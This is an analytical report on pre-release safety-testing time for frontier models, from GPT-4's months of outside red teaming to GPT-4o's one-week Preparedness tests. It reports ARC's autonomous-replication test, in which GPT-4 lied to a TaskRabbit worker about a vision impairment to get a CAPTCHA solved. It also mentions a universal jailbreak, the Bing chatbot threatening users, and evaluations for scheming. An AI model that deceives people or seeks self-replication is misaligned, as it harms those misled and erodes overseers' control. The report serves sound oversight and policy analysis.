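# How long frontier AI models were safety-tested before release, from GPT-4 to the launches of 2025

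## What counts as testing time before release

In pre-release safety testing, an AI company's staff and a few invited outsiders try to find out whether a new model could help someone do serious harm, and whether its safeguards against such harm work. This testing matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at release, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Published figures for its length range from about six months for GPT-4, in 2022–23, to one week for part of the work on GPT-4o in 2024 and "days" for some models of 2025.

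The figures behind this apparent collapse in testing time cover different periods, and some include a good deal besides testing. Comparing them requires some knowledge of how a model gets from training to release.

### From training to release

A model first goes through its main training run, called pre-training, in which it learns patterns from an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a raw "base model". In the next phase, post-training, the developer's staff train the model further on examples from a particular field, or reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. They typically alternate between tuning and testing until the results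 meet their specifications. Along the way they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and outside testers often get one of these rather than the finished product.

The developer builds a system around the model, with a chat interface, tools such as web search, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. The model itself is trained to refuse some requests, but safeguards outside it, such as the filters, may be added late in the process.

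Some kinds of test can start earlier than others. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action. It can start on an unfinished checkpoint. It also needs elicitation, the work on prompts, tools and settings that brings out the most a model can do. Testers often want a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model do harm or break its rules, often tests the safeguards, and in those cases it can't start until they exist. When SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it worked with pre-release checkpoints, including one that did not refuse biological requests, and with two configurations that had their safeguards on, according to OpenAI's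 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The last step is the decision to launch. OpenAI makes this decision under its Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 policy for testing models for catastrophic risks before release. For Astra, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. Developers generally report their safety tests in a system card, which some call a model card.

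In practice, training, testing and use can overlap, so the end of training can be hard to date, and people may already be using a model before its public release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain training for two weeks after AI agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. On 28 August it restarted a large training run, six days before Astra's public release on 3 September. OpenAI's staff had already been using the model, at first under restrictions and only after it had passed a set of tests of its behaviour.

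### Who does the testing

The developer's own teams do most of the testing before release, with the deepest access and the most time, but developers also bring in outside specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes hired red teamers, who stress-test particular safeguards, from subject-matter experts, who try the model on tasks from their own field. For GPT-5, a panel of such experts ran biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI offers its outside assessors payment that never depends on the result, and some decline it.

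In most of the figures on testing time, an external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that applies its own methods and reaches its own conclusions. The few that exist include METR, which tests how much a model can do autonomously, Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming, SecureBio, which covers biology, and Irregular, which covers cyberattacks. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models.

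Two government bodies do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI argued that a state evaluator can draw on national-security expertise that private groups lack. It also thought the science was too young for any outside test to certify a model as safe.

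Almost all of this access has been voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few developers take part, that developers decide whether to give access before launch, and that this access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before release. Access has also been intermittent. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. After that, it seemed to have no special access, according to AI Lab Watch's 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR's own list of evaluation reports is consistent with this, as it has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. Of the 15 entries on the list by late 2026, 12 are partnerships with a developer, and the other three cover Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement.

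Developers also do not have to act on what outsiders find. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it said readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR added that OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions. A few legal regimes have begun to make some of these practices mandatory, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described risk management in the industry as largely voluntary.

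### Four ways to count the days

This report uses "testing window" as the general term for the time available for safety testing before release. The window can be measured in four ways, and the results can differ widely, as an invented schedule shows. Suppose a model's main training run ends on 1 March. Outside evaluators get a checkpoint on 1 May and test it until 8 May. The developer keeps tuning the model, has the final version on 20 May and releases it on 24 May.

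| Measure | What it counts | In the invented schedule | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-to-release interval | Time from the end of the main training run to public release | 1 March to 24 May | 84 |
| Access window | Time from a tester's first access to public release | 1 May to 24 May | 23 |
| Active testing time | The days on which a given tester ran tests | 1 May to 8 May | 7 |
| Final-version testing time | Time spent testing the version that the public gets | 20 May to 24 May | 4 |

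All four numbers are correct for the same launch, though the largest is 21 times the smallest. A company spokesperson could truthfully say that testing took nearly three months, even if a critic truthfully said four days.

Of these measures, the training-to-release interval makes safety testing look longest, because it also includes tuning, product work and any wait for a good launch date. It would be 84 days even if nobody had run a safety test, so it is best read as an upper limit on testing time.

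An access window, the time between a tester receiving a model and its launch, is a closer measure of testing time but can still be too long. miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that a tester who gets a model seven days before launch has not necessarily had seven days to evaluate it. METR received OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September. The model launched on 12 September, so the access window was nine days, with six days of testing. Testers may also lose some of their testing time. Brundage and colleagues list severe limits on the number of queries, software faults that appear only after hours of running, and model updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results.

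Active testing time may or may not include the write-up. UK AISI said its quickest automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A count of days also leaves out the number of people testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) had to assume constant staffing when comparing short evaluations with long ones, so that more days would mean more expert hours. Real evaluators differ a great deal in size, so a week of testing can involve very different amounts of work.

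Final-version testing time is the strictest measure and the hardest to find. The four days in the invented schedule are a maximum, because they assume that the developer's own staff tested until launch. The outsiders, who finished on 8 May, spent no time on the final version. A checkpoint a few weeks old may still give a fair idea of what a model can do, if later tuning adds little, but it is a much worse guide to safeguards, which the developer may still be rebuilding. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts needed six hours of red teaming to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across the board. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside red teamers it had chosen had confirmed the fix. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration.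 Outside testers can be given the final checkpoint, as METR was two months later for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why the public record is patchy

METR's account of that GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation describes the access in some detail but doesn't give the length of the testing. Many launches have no public figure, because a duration becomes public only when a developer puts it in a system card, an evaluator puts it in a report, or somebody tells a journalist. A journalist's source who speaks of "days" may not say which days, or whose testing they mean.

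The list by miclchen gives an idea of how little has been published about testing time. Its author had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, do the research and then spot-checked the results, so the list is more useful for finding sources than as a source itself. It has 13 entries from March 2023 to April 2026 that give some indication of time, with eight for OpenAI releases, four for Anthropic's and one for Google DeepMind's, which reads "a number of weeks". The author cautions that the entries may not represent the industry. A launch with no published duration may have had a month of outside testing, or none. Developers also have an incentive not to disclose a short test, because doing so looks worse than disclosing nothing.

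Contracts explain part of the silence. OpenAI has outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for approval. Its standard terms treat both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Evaluators also have their own reasons for discretion, since they could lose access after a leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) places evaluation timelines for unreleased models under the most restrictive of six levels of secrecy, so only the researchers directly involved may know them. METR has published dates for several models after their launch, so the restriction is not permanent. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing in its reports without naming the testers. Brundage and colleagues observe that this leaves outsiders unable to tell whether those testers are free to discuss their work.

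*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for reporting AI tests. Evaluators would state whether their results came from a pre-release checkpoint and give a timeline from the test runs to publication. If developers and testers had done this since 2023, researchers could compile a history of testing times by looking up dates. For now, they have to work from scattered figures and establish what each one counted.

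Those figures should help show whether testing time fell in 2025 or earlier. In 2025, US policy shifted from AI safety toward AI opportunity, and both government institutes dropped "safety" from their names. If testing times held up through 2024 and fell afterwards, that shift is an obvious possible cause, and reversing it might restore some of the lost time. If testers already got only a week in 2024, when governments were still founding safety institutes, the cause must be older. The most likely one is commercial pressure to release quickly, which electing a government more concerned with safety would not be enough to remove.

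## GPT-4: months of testing, August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 is the baseline for most claims that safety testing has become shorter. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023 and says on its product page that it spent six months making it safer and more aligned. The company's other documents contain enough dates to check what happened in that time.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. "Training" here almost certainly means pre-training, because OpenAI kept tuning the model afterwards.

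| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4's main training run ends, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts |
| Late November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on the older GPT-3.5 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of its new Bing search engine, which runs on an early version of GPT-4 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI's staff run adversarial tests on the launch version |
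| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 to the public |

OpenAI released GPT-4 between 195 and 225 days after training ended, or roughly six and a half to seven and a half months, depending on the day in August when training finished. OpenAI wrote that it had been working on the model and its launch plan since early August, which suggests the interval was near the upper end of that range.

### Six months or eight

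In its launch post, OpenAI described spending six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, using lessons from its adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. OpenAI used the term to mean making the model more factual, easier to steer with instructions and more likely to refuse forbidden requests. An early version of the system card gave eight months for safety research, risk assessment and iteration. A later version changed the figure to six months and added a footnote that some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, had begun before then.

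Eight months is right only if one counts both August and March as full months. The most likely explanation is that the larger number covered everything since the end of training and the smaller one covered the main period of tuning and testing. Neither number is a count of days spent testing. Even the eight-month figure leaves out safety work done before training ended. OpenAI's staff had built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice to compare checkpoints during training. According to the launch post, the first safety work, which included filtering the training data, began at the start of training.

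### Fifty experts and their hours

More than 50 people took part in the outside testing. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, alignment research, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose the fields based partly on problems with earlier models and partly on what users increasingly wanted to do with the technology. It acknowledged that most of its testers had ties to English-speaking, Western countries.

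OpenAI ran the tests in rounds. It started with a guess about where the worst risks lay, had experts test those areas, and adjusted. When its staff added a new layer of safeguards, they repeated the process. The experts found it hard to bring out the behaviour they were looking for in the raw base model. They worked with early versions, including GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but given few safeguards, and then with forerunners of the version it launched.

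Testers put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy, though many answers were too vague to use or contained errors. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a leukaemia drug, this set-up found similar compounds for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address.

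Some testers' accounts were more alarming than OpenAI's. The chemist Andrew White used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, according to *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers. OpenAI wrote in the system card that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The two statements may refer to different set-ups, since White used plug-ins that gave the model scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers.

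OpenAI used the results to change the model. It collected extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse requests for help with making dangerous chemicals, and it used some of the testers' prompts in its refusal training. In that training, a second copy of GPT-4 graded answers against a written rubric that distinguished, for instance, between plain refusals, evasive refusals and answers with forbidden content. The grades became part of the reward. To keep the model from refusing everything, OpenAI also rewarded it for answering harmless questions. On the company's internal tests, the finished GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content. That figure compares two different models, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the testers.

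Security specialists among the testers, including one who had studied cyberattacks on military systems, told Murgia that GPT-4's answers had become considerably safer over the testing period. Many testers called the assessment rigorous. Roya Pakzad, who tested the model in English and Farsi, still found overt stereotypes in later versions, and more invented names and numbers in Farsi than in English.

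Murgia reported that the whole exercise took six months and that each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on it. Only the hours measure active testing time, and for 50 people they add up to between 500 and 2,000. The upper figure is about what one full-time employee works in a year. Most of the testers interviewed earned about $100 an hour, and at that rate the experts' work would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000. These estimates are rough because they apply the interviewees' range to the whole group, and they leave out the work of OpenAI's own staff, who probably put in far more time.

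Testing for the same number of hours in a single week would still have been worse, because the developer could not have retrained the model between rounds and the experts could not have checked whether the new safeguards held. An outside specialist with another job may also find it much easier to spare 30 hours over several months than in a given week.

In April 2025, a Financial Times report on shorter testing at OpenAI cited an unnamed GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into the testing. The tester was recalling events from two years earlier, and outsiders can't check the claim because the system card does not date individual findings. If it is accurate, it is a good argument for giving testers access over a long period, but a weaker one for having them work many hours. Experts joined at different times and put in 10 to 40 hours each, so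 a discovery in the third month may have taken the right person one afternoon.

### ARC's test of autonomous abilities

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR, ran the best-known outside test of GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, which means it could keep itself running, gain money and other resources, and set up copies of itself without human help.

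ARC's researchers put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing step by step, and delegate work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a small amount of money and an account for a language model, could earn more money, make copies of itself and become harder to shut down. They also broke the problem into smaller tasks:

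- carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person
- installing an open-source language model on a new server
- making a sensible overall plan, including a list of its own weak points
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people for small jobs through services such as TaskRabbit.

In the TaskRabbit exercise, which became famous, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

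Even so, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the full task of replicating and gathering resources, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of doing so on its own. The conclusion was tentative because ARC's testing was limited. Its researchers could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks in question, which might have improved its results. They also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could take in longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had held back the earlier versions in ARC's tests. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model, but it launched GPT-4 without either step.

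ARC needed fine-tuning access and the final model, and more time with the same early versions would have provided neither. The researchers were also still working out how to run such tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues), published under the METR name in December 2023, treated the subject more fully. It widened the concept to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which adds the ability to cope with new obstacles.

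The other outside experts had also worked on early versions and forerunners of the launch model. The only dated test of the released version is the one OpenAI's own staff ran on 10 March, four days before the release. They had already tested several similar versions, so this test built on earlier work. GPT-4 is usually cited for its six months of testing, but by the strictest of the four measures, the documented testing time for its final version is four days.

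### Was GPT-4 held back for safety?

People often think that OpenAI had a finished product and held it back for six months to make sure it was safe. OpenAI's account partly supports this. The company wrote that it spent six months on safety work partly because it worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would speed up a race between AI companies and lower their safety standards. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reported that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also described the launch as a decision about safety and thought the safeguards, usage rules and monitoring were together good enough to go ahead.

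OpenAI seems to have spent the six months after pre-training on ordinary product development as well as safety. The model it had in August 2022 was not ready to sell. A base model continues text, and according to the launch post, GPT-4's needed careful prompting even to answer a question. Turning such a model into an assistant takes months of tuning whether or not anyone worries about safety. Ryan Lowe, who co-led alignment work at OpenAI, told Kahn that the company had spent about six months after pre-training on making GPT-4 "both safer and easier to use". The tuning included extra examples of accurate answers, and some of the feedback came from users of ChatGPT, which was not released until late November.

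OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's exam results came mainly from pre-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model and the tuned one did equally well on average. So the abilities that made GPT-4 valuable, and possibly dangerous, were largely there in August 2022. If the Financial Times was right that outside experts tested the model for six months, they were probably using a version that could follow instructions by early autumn. Much of what followed was refusal training, rounds of expert testing, and work on classifiers for detecting misuse, which had little to do with making the model more capable.

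The reply shows that OpenAI did substantial safety work, but not that this work set the launch date. A model can be ready for expert testing long before it is ready to release as a product. GPT-4-early often hedged and refused innocent requests, and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, tuning raised accuracy from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. The safety work and the product work were also largely the same, because a single training process, in which people rated the model's answers, taught GPT-4 both to be useful and to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI has never published the date when it could have released GPT-4 without the safety work, so the length of any delay is unknown.

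OpenAI considered delaying the release further. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect the race between developers. They expected that waiting another six months would slow the race, and that a quieter publicity campaign would too. In the system card, OpenAI explained why quieter publicity might not work but gave no reason for rejecting the delay. It clearly did hold back image input in March 2023, limiting it to a single partner while it prepared for a wider release.

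Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 makes a long safety delay less plausible. Microsoft opened its new Bing to a limited public preview on 7 February 2023, and on the day GPT-4 launched it confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of the model. Members of the public were therefore using a form of GPT-4 five weeks before its official release. If the Bing preview counts as the release, the time from the end of training to release falls to between 160 and 190 days.

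It is unclear how the Bing model relates to the versions in OpenAI's system card, or how much of the expert testing had covered it. Within days of its release, users had published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and Microsoft limited the length of chats. This supports the objection about tuning, because a model that behaved so badly in February was hardly ready for sale the previous autumn. It also means that the two companies were willing to release GPT-4 to the public while work on its safeguards continued. OpenAI seems to have done a good deal of safety testing during development that the model needed anyway, and there is little evidence that it held back a finished model for months.

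### Norm or exception

For other models of the time, the record shows how long passed between training and release, but hardly ever how long testing took. In the GPT-4 launch post, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago", or about March 2022. ChatGPT, which was built on GPT-3.5, came out some eight months later, in late November. This is only a loose comparison, because developers could already use other GPT-3.5 models before then.

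Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. Claude went on sale on the same day as GPT-4 but had been trained earlier, somewhere between nine months and a year before release. Anthropic said that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude is a much clearer case than GPT-4 of a company holding back a model, but the decision concerned the race between developers and doesn't show how long anyone tested Claude.

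By this measure, GPT-4's seven months or so look unexceptional for a model trained in 2022, though three models from two companies are too few to establish a norm. GPT-4 does stand out for its outside testing, in which dozens of experts returned to successive versions over several months. All three models had also finished their main training before ChatGPT showed how large the market was, which made each month of waiting more expensive for developers.

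## GPT-4o: one week for the catastrophic-risk tests, May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single neural network handles text, images and sound. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code but ran much faster and cost developers half as much. GPT-4o was the first major model to be tested under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a member of the company's preparedness team later confirmed that the tests took place in a single week.

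OpenAI had published the framework five months earlier. It then covered four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model was rated low, medium, high or critical in each category, and its highest rating became its overall rating. The rules OpenAI published with the system card allowed it to release a model only if the overall rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower, so on paper a bad result that week could have stopped the launch.

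### The Washington Post's account

The Washington Post reported on the testing in July 2024, in an article the Sun Journal also carried. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet it. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the product. Employees complained about the schedule, but the testers still had to fit the evaluations into one week. One person told the Post that the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and said "we basically failed at the process".

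That person was one of three anonymous sources, all of whom feared retaliation. The Post described them as "familiar with the matter" without giving their jobs. The one who said "we" had probably taken part in the testing or worked close to it, while the other two may have heard about it from colleagues. Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI treated its much-praised new protocol as an afterthought.

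The Post also cited two former employees by name, but neither witnessed the tests. William Saunders, a research engineer, had resigned in February, before the testing, and spoke of a general pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who co-led a separate team on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

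The best evidence for the one-week figure comes from a member of OpenAI's preparedness team who confirmed it. That person had helped plan the tests and had good reason to make the schedule sound longer. Both sides therefore accept that the tests took one week, but they disagree about whether that was long enough.

### OpenAI's replies

The preparedness-team member, who also spoke anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem and in April agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the evaluations revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

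A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. The team member did not think his colleagues had skimped on the tests, but he said that this had not been the best way to do them. The team concluded afterwards that it should not test this way again, and he said that they were "rethinking our whole way of doing it."

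OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, in line with its voluntary commitments to the White House, and had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She added that the company had committed to allocating more time in future.

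The preparations make the one-week testing period look better, because a team with finished tests and evaluators on call can do much more in seven days than one starting from nothing. The fallback plan was also a sensible response to the risk of an alarming result. But it offered no protection against a result that the testers missed or misread, and a review group with limited time was less likely to catch the mistake. The plan also partly supports the complaint about the party, because OpenAI was going to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found, and the results could only affect which one.

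Nobody outside the company could check much of this at the time. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the Post there were no meaningful assurances that AI companies faithfully followed their internal policies.

### Red teaming from March to June

OpenAI published the system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch and only after the Post's article. Until then, the public had little more than the launch announcement, in which OpenAI said that GPT-4o scored no higher than medium in any category and that more than 70 outside experts had red-teamed it.

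In the card, OpenAI described a much longer effort. More than 100 outside red teamers, from 29 countries and with 45 languages between them, had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June. They worked in four phases:

- Ten people tried early checkpoints that were still in development, one question and answer at a time.
- Thirty people tested checkpoints with early safeguards, some of them in longer conversations.
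- Sixty-five people tested later checkpoints and candidates for release, and their findings went into further work on the safeguards.
- Sixty-five people tested the final candidates by talking to them in OpenAI's iPhone app.

Most of this work concerned speech, the model's new feature. Red teamers looked for erotic and violent content, misinformation, bias, impersonation and breaches of privacy, among other things. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built a separate program that compares the model's voice with the approved one and cuts off the output if they don't match. It also trained the model not to identify people by their voices, and the share of such requests it correctly refused rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. Improvements like these take repeated rounds of testing and retraining, which would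 be hard to fit into a single week.

The one-week and four-month figures are compatible because they describe different work. The red teamers were outsiders who tested a series of unfinished models, while the Preparedness tests were OpenAI's own dangerous-capability evaluations and mostly used text alone. OpenAI wrote that it had run Preparedness evaluations throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The week in May was most likely this final sweep, which would explain why the team had already tested an earlier version and was waiting for the new one.

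If so, the week was active testing time on something very close to the released model, and figures for final-version testing are rare. Counting only that kind of testing, GPT-4 had at most four documented days, so GPT-4o's week was not obviously a reduction.

The red-teaming figure also needs correcting, because only about ten of its roughly sixteen weeks came before the 13 May launch. OpenAI did not date the four phases, but the number of outside experts grew from "70+" in the launch announcement to "100+" in the card, so some of them probably joined after the launch. The May release produced only text, and the new voice feature was still unreleased. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one* reported that OpenAI had put voice off until the autumn because of continuing safety tests. Red teaming in June was therefore still pre-release testing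 for voice, but not for the text model, which millions of people were already using.

METR and Apollo Research also did their testing, which the card reports, after the text launch. METR gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4. Apollo used 14 tasks to test whether the model could reason about itself and about what others believe. It concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning gaming its overseers in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI did not break its own rules by launching without these results, since its framework called for outside auditors only if the risks seemed high enough.

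### A week or nine days

On 27 September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had described rushed launches and inadequate safety testing at OpenAI, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) said the Journal had also reported that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns that the model was too risky to deploy.

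The most detailed version appeared in Fortune on 1 October 2024, in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). The reporters credited the Journal with reporting parts of the timeline first and said several sources had independently confirmed it to them. One source said teams had only nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not move.

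According to the sources, OpenAI scheduled its launch event for 13 May to draw attention away from Google, which planned to present new AI features at its developer conference the next day. OpenAI denied this and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determined when it released models. If the sources are right, OpenAI was already limiting safety tests because of a competitor's schedule in May 2024, eight months before the change of government in Washington and while the White House was still asking companies to keep their promises on testing.

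The seven-day and nine-day figures are compatible. The model may have arrived nine days before the launch, on about 4 May, and the team may have spent one week of that time running the Preparedness tests. The nine days may also have included other safety work. The table lists these figures beside those for red teaming.

| Figure | Source | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| One week | The Post's sources and OpenAI's preparedness team | Active testing time for the Preparedness tests on the launch version |
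| Nine days | A source of Kahn and colleagues | Access window for OpenAI's internal safety teams |
| About ten weeks | OpenAI's system card, counted to 13 May | Access window for the first outside red teamers |
| About sixteen weeks | OpenAI's system card, counted to late June | The whole red-teaming period, including about six weeks after the text launch |

The accounts conflict more seriously on whether the tests were finished. The preparedness-team member said a week was enough to complete them. Kahn and colleagues reported that at launch the safety testing was "not entirely concluded or verified", and that the team had made only a preliminary assessment that GPT-4o was safe. Perhaps the team had run every test but not checked all the results, in which case both statements could be roughly true. Or Fortune's source may have been counting tests outside the framework.

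There is less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests. All three news organisations relied on anonymous current or former insiders, some of whom may have been the same people.

### What the tests found

The system card gives the results as of August. For some tests OpenAI trained special versions of the model, such as a research version that answered dangerous biological questions without refusing.

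| Category | Main results | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | With ten attempts at each of 172 hacking puzzles, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat, with help from either the internet or GPT-4o; the gain from the model fell short of the medium threshold | Low |
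| Persuasion | The model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional writers' articles, but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons | Medium, by a small margin |
| Autonomous action | The model never completed the tasks on copying itself and acquiring resources in 100 trials, though it managed some of the steps | Low |

The model was so far from being dangerous in cybersecurity and autonomous action that another week of testing would probably not have changed the rating. The employees who expected it to pass had good reason to. It came much closer to being dangerous in persuasion, the category in which somebody challenged the result.

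After the launch, according to a source of Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher at OpenAI found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, and told colleagues that the risk might really be "high". Under the framework, OpenAI could not have released a model with that rating unless safeguards brought it down to medium. The company replied that the higher scores came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the actual risk, and it kept the rating at medium in the August system card. Kahn and colleagues did not report what the flaw was, so outsiders have little basis for judging who was right. The episode supports longer testing in both cases, because either the tests in May missed a result that should have stopped the launch, or OpenAI's staff were still working out how to measure persuasion after the model was in public use.

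OpenAI was still developing its persuasion tests. For the voice version, it ran a study in which more than 3,800 participants listened to political audio clips or talked with the model, then surveyed them again a week later. The model's clips had 78% of the effect of clips made by humans, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person. Both effects had almost disappeared by the follow-up survey. OpenAI rated voice as low risk. A study with a one-week follow-up can hardly have fitted into the single week of testing in May, so at least some results in the card must come from before or after that week. This doesn't show that the text tests were unfinished, because the May launch didn't include the voice feature.

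OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. One safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that this was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a release, but Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake.

In defending the launch, OpenAI also told Axios that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, which it said affirmed its confidence in the risk assessment. This is weak evidence about the testing, because a model that solved none of the college-level hacking puzzles was unlikely to cause a catastrophe of the kind the framework covers, however long anyone had tested it.

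### What the lawsuits add

Families of people who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have since sued OpenAI, citing the rushed launch as part of their case. According to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, published by the advocacy group Focus on the Family, the families allege in their filings that OpenAI first planned to release GPT-4o in late 2024, but that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the launch to 13 May after learning of Google's plans. If the allegation is true, the testers lost months they had been counting on, which would fit with the preparedness team's discovery in April that time would be tight.

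The parents in that case also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. In Fortune's account, Murati turned the safety teams down. Both accounts could be true if Altman had set the date and Murati was passing on the decision.

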